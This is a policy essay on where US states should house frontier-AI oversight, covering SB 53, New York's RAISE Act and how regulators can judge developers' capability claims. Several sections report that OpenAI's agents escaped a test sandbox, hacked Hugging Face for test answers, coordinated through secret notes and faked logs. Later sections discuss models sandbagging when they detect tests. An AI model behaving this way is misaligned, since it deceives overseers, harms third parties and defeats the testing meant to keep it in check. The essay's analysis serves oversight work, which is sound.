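Officials who supervise one industry hear mostly from that industry. The staff of a frontier-model office would spend their careers talking to perhaps a dozen companies, whereas a department that also deals with hospitals, farmers and insurers has those groups watching it too. If officials drift towards the views they hear most, a single-industry office should be easier to capture. Oldham wanted the office but took this danger seriously. The initiative made "bias favoring regulated entities" a ground for dismissal and required members to sign a public promise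 to put the public interest first.

Putting the work inside a larger department may not do much to prevent capture. The three people there who read AI reports would still deal with the same dozen companies, and the farmers the department serves would have no reason to care how well those three did their job. A separate office is also easier for journalists and legislators to watch. Judging which effect is larger requires evidence of how regulators have behaved in practice.

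A second worry is that the office would expand. Officials need work to justify their budgets, and they can create more of it if they also define whom the law covers. Anthropic had a similar worry about the Frontier Model Division in 2024. Oldham's text also favored broader coverage. The commission would have had 90 days to respond to evidence that its threshold missed dangerous models, but 180 days to respond to evidence that the threshold caught harmless ones. The Legislature could not have narrowed the law without voter approval.

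A legislature can guard against this with a narrow list of duties and an expiry date. Oldham also included some protections. The commission could impose obligations only for harms that a company's own systems caused, and judges could decide afresh whether an obligation was proportionate. But Oldham wrote the broadest part of the commission's remit, which covered job losses and the concentration of power, into the initiative from the start, so no official had to stretch the law to reach them.

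Early rules may also lock in poor tests. AEI argues that when a technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, regulation should begin with mandatory transparency, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices in governance can shape a system for a long time. For example, until the commission wrote its own criteria, the initiative would have required a company to give notice if a model improved by 20 percent on any of four benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and mathematics (MMLU, HumanEval, MATH and GSM8K). When Oldham filed the text, the leading models this rule was meant to catch already scored above 84 percent on all four, so a 20 percent improvement was impossible because it would have put their scores above 100 percent.

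Other triggers in the initiative, such as training compute, would still have worked, and the commission could have named new benchmarks by notice. This is the best answer to the objection, because a competent office can replace a bad test in weeks, while a bad test in a statute stays until legislators revise it. Waiting for better tests is also risky. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, and governments that delay may leave the public exposed to serious risks.

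Confidential reports are also worth stealing, and a central archive would put them in one place. California's *SB 53* exempts them, along with whistleblowers' reports, from public records requests. Oldham went further, requiring secure facilities and making unauthorized disclosure a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Neither measure would do much to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the reports.

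Still, developers already keep the same information on their own servers, so the state's copy is an additional target, not the only one. The state can reduce the danger by requesting only the detail its staff will use. One well-guarded archive is also easier to defend than copies held by several agencies, which favours a dedicated office and counts against Narayan's plan to circulate the reports among states.

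### Leaving it to other agencies or the courts

If an AI system gives bad medical advice or disrupts a power grid, the people who understand the damage work for health and energy regulators. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that such regulators could use their existing powers to address many of the risks that incident reports reveal, possibly without new authority specific to AI. This is a strong argument for sending them the reports, but a weaker one for having nobody else read them. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during internal testing, no health or energy regulator had any reason to be watching. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that governments look for such gaps, where new authority may be necessary.

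The most radical alternative is to rely on liability and disclosure instead of a supervising office, much as Anthropic proposed in its 2024 letter. Supporters can argue that a company knows better than any official how to prevent harm, and that customers, insurers and journalists can judge the practices it discloses. FREOPP calls the instinct to adjust liability rules instead of creating agencies "at least defensible".

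Liability works less well for the largest harms, since no company can pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, even if an accident costs a trillion. Liability also still requires discretion. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by failing to provide proper safeguards and monitoring, so someone must now decide what proper safeguards would have been. A specialist office would have faced the same technical question, with more relevant knowledge but perhaps less independence than a judge.

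### Should a state do this at all?

Some opponents of state offices want Congress to pre-empt, or override, state laws on frontier models. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* argues that California and New York should not set AI policy for the nation. Thierer says the usual defence of state regulation, that states can experiment and learn from each other, fails when one or two large states impose their rules on companies everywhere.

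Kevin Frazier gives a technical reason for the same conclusion in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Farmers can build separate pig pens to satisfy California's rules, but training a second frontier model for one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking. Any state rule that changes how a developer trains its model therefore changes the model that everyone else gets.

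Frazier's point applies to rules about training but hardly to reporting, because a company can send the same document to every state. Oldham tried to address his point by limiting the commission's power over training to work done in California or with data that a company had obtained illegally from Californians. Companies could also have satisfied the commission with special settings for users in the state. But those settings would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking out of an internal test. A state office cannot tackle some of the worst dangers without affecting the rest of the country.

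Duplication is a more practical complaint. If state and federal officials both review the same reports, companies do the paperwork twice and the two offices compete to hire the same few experts. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois have dealt with the paperwork by letting developers meet some of their obligations through substantially equivalent federal standards. The competition for experts remains, because every state that wants to judge the reports itself still needs people qualified to do so.

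The complaint also assumes that the federal government is regulating frontier AI. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* describes states as regulating in a "federal legislative vacuum". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

Some members of Congress want to fill the gap. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).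 The following month Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By early December nobody had formally introduced the June draft (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

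If Congress replaces state reporting with federal reporting to a competent office, the country loses little and developers gain a single set of rules. If it suspends state laws before that office is ready, there could be three years in which no government has both the right to demand these reports and the staff to read them. A state can't prevent this through the wording of its own law. Under Oldham's text, only an explicit federal statement or a direct conflict could override it, but federal courts decide that question, and they also strike down state laws that obstruct the purposes of federal ones.

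### Four places to put the work

| Location | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New division of a department | California's abandoned Frontier Model Division | Its staff have no other duties | Its leaders and budget depend on politicians and the parent department |
| Existing agency | California's Office of Emergency Services | It is already running and can add specialists | AI competes with other emergencies for attention |
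| Independent commission | The proposed California AI Safety Commission | Fixed terms protect members who make unpopular decisions | It takes time to set up and is hard to correct |
| Federal body | The US Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models | One team can serve the whole country | If it fails or changes course, there may be no substitute |

An existing agency could start sooner. Oldham's commission would have had 180 days to begin work and up to 150 more to replace its interim threshold with a permanent definition, which might therefore have arrived 11 months after the vote. A commission is more independent, which matters most if the regulator can block a model's release, because a governor or a large employer then has the most reason to pressure it. A federal body makes the best use of scarce experts. A division inside a department is a compromise, more focused than an existing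 agency but less protected from pressure than a commission.

California's legislators now seem to prefer the existing agency, even for the most demanding work. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency, with help from evaluators whom the state assigns to large developers. State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would let the same office limit how much computing power companies use for frontier research and require them to use a minimum share of it to reduce risk. Newsweek reports that Bonta sponsors both bills.

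An emergency-management agency is used to deciding quickly with incomplete information, which would help with the shutdown power, but setting a research budget for an AI company is a different kind of task. If these bills pass, the Office of Emergency Services will need as large a team of AI specialists as a dedicated division would have had, and California will have something close to the Frontier Model Division inside that office.

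### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether a state can keep qualified staff, whether single-industry regulators serve their industries more often than broader ones do, whether companies would leave California, and how long a safety test stays useful. People on both sides could in principle change their minds by looking at the record.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose everyone accepted that a three-month delay would cut the chance of a disaster from two in a thousand to one in a thousand, but would also postpone a useful medicine by three months. Some people would accept the delay and others would not, depending on how they weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a likely but smaller loss. People also disagree about whether they would most trust an official, a jury or a company with a decision that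 nobody can make with confidence, and about whether Californians should be allowed to make choices that affect people who cannot vote there.

The sort of disagreement can be hard to tell, because people often give factual reasons for positions they hold on other grounds. Asking what would change their minds helps. McKay's doubts about the Office of Emergency Services should fade if the office hires good people, but Thierer would still object even if California employed the best model testers in the world.

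## What do California and New York do with the reports they receive?

Frontier developers have had to send reports to California since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, the Attorney General enforces the law, and the Department of Technology advises the Legislature on which companies and models the law should cover. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not cover the year's best-known AI incident, and the state is considering whether to let the Office of Emergency Services shut models down.

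### Filing a report in California

Developers and members of the public file incident reports through a secure online portal. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it counts as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model.

A company could meet the reporting requirements in one paragraph. It would not have to attach the model's logs, explain which safeguards failed, or say whether the danger had passed. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to.

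*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what an official would still want to know about OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face: how hard it was to escape the sandbox (the isolated computer system in which the test ran), whether the instructions pushed the models towards cheating, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. An official would need these answers to tell whether the event was a careless mistake in one laboratory or a sign of what these models will do elsewhere.

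The Office of Emergency Services can ask developers such questions and could add questions to its form, but nothing in the reporting section requires developers to answer or lets the office compel them to. The only regulations the section authorizes would let developers meet an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of California's.

A developer may send its 24-hour warning of imminent danger to the police rather than the emergency office, which might not hear of the danger until the ordinary 15-day report arrives.

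### Who reads the reports, and who else may see them

The portal is on the website of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of the emergency office. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has the link beside an offer of free membership in a cybersecurity information-sharing group for local governments. The unit's duties, which CounselStack reproduces, include warning of cyberattacks and assessing risks to critical infrastructure and computer networks.

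The portal's location suggests that the centre's analysts read the reports first. If so, they are well placed to assess a report about a model that broke into a server, but less well placed to assess one about a model that helped design a biological virus or hid its abilities from its testers. The office has at least one specialist in frontier AI policy, Michael Chen.

Staff must review developers' incident reports, but the reporting section does not require them to review the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

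The summaries also depend on how much assessment the company chooses to do. A developer must summarize "any assessments" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law sets no minimum for what an assessment must include. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards a company for assessing less, or less rigorously, because it then has less to disclose. A careful developer could look more dangerous in its summaries than a careless one, and an inexperienced reader might not see why.

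Officials may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list of reports they may share does not include the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena call restrictions of this kind confusing, because these are the documents most likely to matter for national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility. The state's Department of Technology could receive incident reports to help it recommend a better definition of a frontier model, but the section does not provide for it to see the summaries, which may describe the most capable models in existence.

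The public will get much less. From January 2027, the emergency office must send the Governor and Legislature an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. With so few frontier developers, the office will struggle to include useful detail without revealing which company is involved. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* distinguishes telling the state about an incident from telling the public. California requires companies to disclose data breaches but has no matching rule for a model that escapes its test environment.

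When a company breaks the law, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Sidley's copy of the bill. The law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and it matters mostly because it comes with a public lawsuit.

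### The incident that California did not require OpenAI to report

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safety filters switched off, and the models had found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test.

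Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. This may be the clearest public example so far of the office applying SB 53 to a real event, but whether the hack met the threshold is less clear than Snow suggested.

Nobody was hurt, which rules out the three kinds of critical safety incident that require actual harm. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer, which counts only if it happens outside tests designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

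The law's exclusion for tests is worded more narrowly than KQED suggested. KQED reported that the exclusion expressly covers the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking inside a sealed environment. Arnold and Llerena think it arguably did not count as a test designed to produce a break-in at a real company.

In July it was harder to say whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew if they had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their findings. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had found a message board where they left each other secret notes, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. This is good evidence of deception, and it appeared more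 than two weeks after Snow testified.

The best argument for Snow's conclusion is the requirement of increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to satisfy, since the financial damage was small and the path from this event to mass casualties is long. Even after reading METR's findings, an official could reasonably have decided that this requirement wasn't met, but only by judging whether hundreds of agents cooperating to mislead their developer make a disaster more likely. Researchers disagree about that, and a background in emergency management does little to help an official decide.

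Under the law's definition of an incident, a developer must work out what an event means before it has to report it, even though one purpose of reporting is to let the state help with that. Widening the definition would still not bring in models below the compute threshold, which the law doesn't cover however badly they behave.

### What else the first year showed

After OpenAI's hack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and none of them triggered the California law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in which agents hijacked a German website in May. The public learned of these events from the companies or the press.

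OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was limited. The company let METR and Redwood examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the report was good but left open what OpenAI knew and when. A regulator with the power to demand records could have asked OpenAI for that information.

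In California, the Attorney General had that power. Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about its models' security around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued in mid-November (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). So California could act on an event that SB 53 had missed, but it took about four months to get to court, and prosecutors did the work rather than the office that reviews incident reports.

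Outsiders have also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 itself. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its own safety framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying its framework required those protections only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. In September, the group also alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

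The second allegation is fairly easy to check, because it only requires finding out whether a document is public. Checking the first takes both a lawyer and an engineer, because someone must decide what the framework meant and then test or estimate how long the model could work without help. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. The company is therefore held to its own wording, and a vaguely worded framework is harder to violate.

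Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her committee scheduled another hearing for 27 October to review the law's results, according to the California Assembly's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*. If the committee responsible for the law could not tell in August whether companies were obeying it, SB 53 had not yet given legislators the information they wanted. This does not mean that the emergency office read its reports badly. A low number of reports could mean that companies were hiding incidents or that few incidents met the definition.

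A spokesperson for the office defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that it was not meant to capture all the security problems that AI companies have. That is a fair point, because an office that received reports of every minor lapse would have trouble finding the serious ones. But an escape by hundreds of agents is far more serious than a minor lapse, and even OpenAI wanted the law to cover more.

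### New York's office in a financial regulator

New York copied much of SB 53's language but built a different kind of office around it.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Register of large developers | None required | Developers file disclosure statements |
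| Follow-up questions | Office may ask, but has no clear power to insist | Office may require answers through its rules |
| Who pays | The state budget | Developers |
| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York sends incident reports to the Department of Financial Services, an odd choice for overseeing AI safety. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have sent them to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, an arrangement similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that changed the recipient before she signed the bill.

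The department's existing work supervising banks and insurers suggests why. Since 2017, its cybersecurity rule has required them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The department already bills the companies it oversees for the cost of supervision. It has also licensed cryptocurrency businesses since 2015, so it has some experience of building a team to supervise a technology its existing staff did not know. A financial supervisor deals with the same companies year after year and expects to question what they say about themselves, while an emergency agency mostly deals with a company after something has gone wrong.

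Those habits would carry over better than the department's technical knowledge. A bank examiner can check a loan book against industry-wide accounting standards, but no equivalent standards exist for testing whether a model can help build a weapon. A person trained to spot an overvalued mortgage will not notice that a tester gave a model too few attempts at a task. The new office will need AI specialists as much as California's does.

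The office's power to make rules addresses one of Arnold and Llerena's main complaints. If incident reports contain too little detail, the office can require more without new legislation. For example, it could require a timeline of when the company noticed the problem, or the relevant part of the model's logs. But staff must know what to ask for, because a form full of trivial questions would burden companies and still miss the important information.

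The disclosure statements give the office a list of the companies that accept the law covers them, so officials will know whose reports to expect and can notice when one is missing. The list will omit any company that wrongly believes its models fall below the threshold, or falsely claims they do to avoid the law.

A 72-hour deadline gets news to the state sooner, but early reports are often wrong. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. A company reporting three days after the first alarm might have known little more than that some agents were behaving strangely. So New York's office will have to treat the first report as the start of an inquiry, which takes more staff time than filing a complete report.

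New York's Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General also has a new AI unit. By handling such cases regularly, its lawyers should learn when a technical claim is doubtful and which experts to call, which a general consumer-protection lawyer would have to work out each time. The unit also gives the state a second team with a reason to look closely at developers, in case the financial regulator becomes too lenient with them. However, both offices will want to hire the same few people.

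None of these arrangements has been tested by a real incident yet. The Department of Financial Services has better legal tools than California's emergency office, but whether it can use them depends on whom it hires. It will have no record to judge until reports begin to arrive in January.

Illinois has joined California and New York in requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Its law, SB 315, defines these incidents in the same words as the other two states' laws. This spares companies from following three sets of rules, but it also means that a breakout like OpenAI's might not be reportable in any of the three states. Arnold and Llerena also use Illinois as their example of where a valuable internal-use report could be "locked away in a state agency".

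### California's plans for 2027

Newsom responded to the summer's incidents on 18 September with California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency about two months to advise on changing the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider independent checks on companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments; outside auditors working inside the laboratories; a "kill switch" for frontier models; and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent losses of control.

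The agency's November report goes further than the order, which had asked about a switch that companies would build. The report recommends that companies develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. It also adds the two state powers that Newsom announced, to order a shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, neither of which was on the order's list.

The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, whom the Governor of California named in announcing the report: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. All four know how governments and technology companies work, and Reich has advised the US AI Safety Institute. But the emergency office would have to exercise the state's powers at short notice and under pressure from a company's lawyers, which is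 harder than advising on what those powers should be.

Legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 less than three weeks later. According to Newsweek, AB 1 would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it. This would extend oversight to the stage at which the Hugging Face hack happened, when OpenAI was testing a model that no customer had used. AB 1 would also strengthen whistleblower protections.

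SB 27, which addresses the pace of research, would require developers to publish independently verified monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The emergency office could control that division and delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research.

### From receiving reports to giving orders

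An emergency order is useful only if the office learns of the danger in time to act. The models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions against Hugging Face within hours, and Hugging Face stopped them before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. A report filed 15 days after discovery would have offered lessons but come too late for a shutdown. The best chance to intervene was probably in May, when OpenAI first saw irregular activity, but no law required OpenAI to report that activity. California needs a wider definition of an incident and faster reporting at least as much as it needs the shutdown power.

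The office would then have to decide what to shut down. AB 1 would let it suspend a model's training, use or release. Stopping a release would inconvenience people waiting for the product, while stopping use could cut off hospitals and businesses that already depend on it. Stopping training might not help, because existing copies could keep running. The Hugging Face attack involved more than one model, including one that OpenAI had already released, and the company might have ended it by halting a single test. An official needs to know how the company's systems fit together, or have help from someone who does, to choose the narrowest order that would work. If anyone can download a model's weights, an order to the developer would not reach the copies already in circulation.

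Emergency managers have relevant experience, because they order evacuations before they know where a fire will go and accept that some orders will turn out to have been unnecessary. But they can see a fire from the air, and forecasters have studied thousands of earlier ones. With a frontier model, the main source of information is the company that would lose money from the order, and there are few past cases. State-assigned evaluators, which AB 1 would also introduce, could give the office a second opinion.

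Staff would also need rules for deciding which incidents deserve an order. Newsom's announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Suspending a model every time would have halted much useful testing and taught companies to look less hard for problems, but if officials never used the power, they would forget how to. *Trust but Verify* lists the triage of incident information among the choices that California still has to make under SB 53. A triage mistake under that law wastes only some attention, while under AB 1, suspending too often or too rarely could do real damage.

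SB 27 would require expertise closer to accounting than to emergency response. Suppose a company uses half its computing power for customers, 45 percent for research and 5 percent to reduce risk, and the office orders it to raise the share for reducing risk to 10 percent. The company trains a model on hacking tasks, partly to learn how such a model might attack and partly to make it a better programmer. If it counts that training as risk reduction, it can comply without changing its work. Someone at the office, or a verifier it trusts, would have to understand the research well enough to object. They would also have to defend the 10 percent figure, though there is no established method for setting it.

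These powers would also attract far more pressure than receiving reports does. The emergency office belongs to the Governor's administration, which lets it move quickly and makes it clear whom voters should blame for a bad order. But it also keeps the decision close to a governor who may want to protect a large employer or punish a company that has funded an opponent. Today such a governor could influence little more than how the office reads a report, but under the new bills they could help decide which company may keep training its models.

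An office that halts a billion-dollar project should expect to be in court within days and will need a record of evidence that a judge can follow. Some companies may argue that federal law bars the order, and Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with parts of California's plans. Supporters of the bills reply that the state cannot wait for these questions to be settled. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses the uncertainty.

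If he is right, the order in which California adds these powers matters a great deal. The state could immediately give the emergency office the right to demand logs and question engineers, since staff would do little harm by using it clumsily and would learn how the companies work. They would then have some practice judging evidence before they had to decide whether to switch something off.

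## What must a regulator understand to judge a claim about a model's capabilities?

The claim "this model does not cross our threshold for biological risk" depends on the developer's choices as well as its measurements. The developer picks a threat and a test to stand in for it. It decides how hard to push the model, scores the answers, compares the score with a threshold it wrote itself, and judges whether the result is good enough to go ahead. A regulator needs to know what a bad choice looks like at each step, and it needs to see the evidence. The non-profit METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is an unusually clear example of how much skill and access each matter.

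### Choosing a threat and a test

"Biological risk" could refer to the risk from a novice who needs help with every step of a known method, or from a trained scientist attempting something new. A model might be a great help to one and useless to the other. A developer that studies only the novice can honestly report a low risk and miss the risk from the scientist. So a reviewer would start by asking who the imagined attacker is, what that person lacks, and which other threats the developer considered and dropped.

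Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people build a weapon, so developers measure something similar but harmless. Written exam questions are cheap and easy to repeat, but many people who pass exams lack practical laboratory skills. A trial in which volunteers do harmless lab work, some with the model's help and some without, is more realistic. But it takes months, and the company may have a newer model by the time it ends.

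A score means little without something to compare it with. A model's score of 25 percent on a test is much less reassuring if experts get 30 percent. A reviewer should also ask what score would have changed the company's decision, because if nobody at the company can name one, the test played no part in that decision.

Tests also stop being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly, because they can no longer separate a dangerous model from a merely good one. Testers call such tests saturated. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR and concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure.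 When a developer runs out of hard tests, it has to rely on softer evidence such as staff surveys, so a reviewer needs to understand surveys as well.

### Getting the model to try

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, starts with choosing which version to test. Companies train the models they release to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal gets the same score as a failure, but the model might still be able to do the task for a user who persuades it to comply, or for a thief who steals the weights and trains the refusals away. A tester who wants to measure ability therefore needs a version that doesn't refuse.

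That version then needs good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies run their own models with vastly more computing power than outsiders do, and so get much more out of them. A test run with little computing power can understate what the same model will do with much more. Testers may also train the model further on similar tasks, which sometimes brings out an ability that no prompt had revealed. But enough extra training would teach the model something new, and the score would then overstate what the original could do.

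The most useful thing a reviewer can ask for is a record of how the score changed as the testers worked, because the final score alone doesn't show whether more work would have raised it. If the score rose from 5 to 12 to 19 percent over three weeks and the testers then stopped, the true figure is at least 19 percent and probably higher. If it stayed at 19 percent for the last two weeks, that may be the model's limit.

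### Scores, thresholds and judgment

Someone has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. If a plan has nine correct steps and one wrong one, a strict marker fails it, although a competent attacker might fix that step in an afternoon. The marker is increasingly another AI model, which makes its own mistakes. Reviewers can check the marking by re-marking a sample of transcripts, the full records of what the model did, but they need to know enough biology or programming to do so.

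The developer then compares the score with its own threshold, and the threshold's wording can decide the outcome. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for crossing it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the faster progress must plausibly be due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Applying these conditions means deciding which earlier period was the fastest, how long a rate must last to be "sustained", and how much evidence makes an explanation plausible. A reviewer would want to know whether the company made these choices before or after it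 saw the results.

The last step is a judgment that usually draws on several tests. People most often confuse "the model can't do this" with "our filters would stop anyone from using it to do this". The first claim needs evidence about the model's ability and the second about the filters. A company can switch from the first to the second within a sentence when the first starts to look weak. It helps to ask who made the judgment, who disagreed, and how close to the launch date it was made.

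### A worked example

Suppose that under a company's framework, a model crosses the threshold for biological risk if it succeeds in more than 10 percent of attempts at a long troubleshooting exercise, which biologists designed as a harmless stand-in for dangerous work. Testers run the exercise 20 times on the version the company plans to release, and the model fails every time. The company reports a success rate of 0 percent and concludes that the model is well below the threshold.

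A generalist would check that the company ran the test its framework promised, that it did so before release, that the right officer signed, and that the result of 0 is below the limit of 10. All of these checks would pass, and the margin would look comfortable.

A specialist would first check whether 20 attempts are enough to support the company's claim. A model that succeeds one time in twenty will fail 20 times in a row more than a third of the time, since 0.95^20 is about 0.36. The specialist would then calculate the highest true success rate that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of 20 straight failures. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent, so the company's evidence is compatible with a model that exceeds the company's own 10 percent threshold. Nine more failures, for 29 in a row, would have lowered that rate to just under 10 percent.

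The specialist then reads the transcripts and finds that the model refused to take part in 12 of the 20 attempts, which leaves eight real attempts.

| Result | Highest true success rate that remains plausible | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| No success in 8 attempts | 31% | 98% |
| No success in 20 attempts | 14% | 78% |
| No success in 300 attempts | 1% | 10% |

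At the specialist's request, the company runs the exercise 300 more times, with better tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The model succeeds 15 times, or 5 percent, and the true rate probably lies between about 3 and 8 percent. The rise from 0 to 5 percent may alarm the generalist, but the specialist is more comfortable than before because there is now decent evidence that the true rate is below 10 percent.

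A threshold of 10 percent success on single attempts may be too high, because repeated tries add up, as they did in the hacking test that the four lawyers misread. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in ten. How much this matters depends on whether the user can recognize a success. A hacker knows at once when a break-in has worked, so ten tries are better than one, but a novice with ten sets of laboratory advice, only one of them right, may have no idea which to follow. Only someone who knows the subject can tell which case applies.

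The 300 attempts also have a weakness, since they all use the same exercise and the model might do much better on a slightly different one. Thirty exercises with ten attempts each would give a better estimate of its general ability, though a less precise one for any single task.

Specialists can also err by demanding too much evidence. No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model's success rate is zero, so a reviewer who keeps asking for more attempts can delay any model indefinitely. Part of the skill is knowing when the remaining doubt is too small to matter, which depends on how much harm a success could cause.

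### When the model notices the test

All this assumes that a model behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere. In 2025 Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, or do a dangerous task badly on purpose. In either case, the developer could report its results honestly and still be wrong about the model.

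In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test, so a model can get a score it hasn't earned. The agents also faked activity logs, which a reviewer would rely on to check how a test had gone.

Testers have some defences against a model that underperforms when it detects a test. They can make the test look more like ordinary work, search the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test, or train it further on the task and see whether its score rises more than a small amount of practice would explain. None of these methods is conclusive. A reviewer should expect a developer to have tried them and reported the results, and should be wary of a report that doesn't mention the problem.

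### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for years. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. In 2026 it reviewed several of Anthropic's claims, and the amount of access it had varied widely.

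In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and said its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

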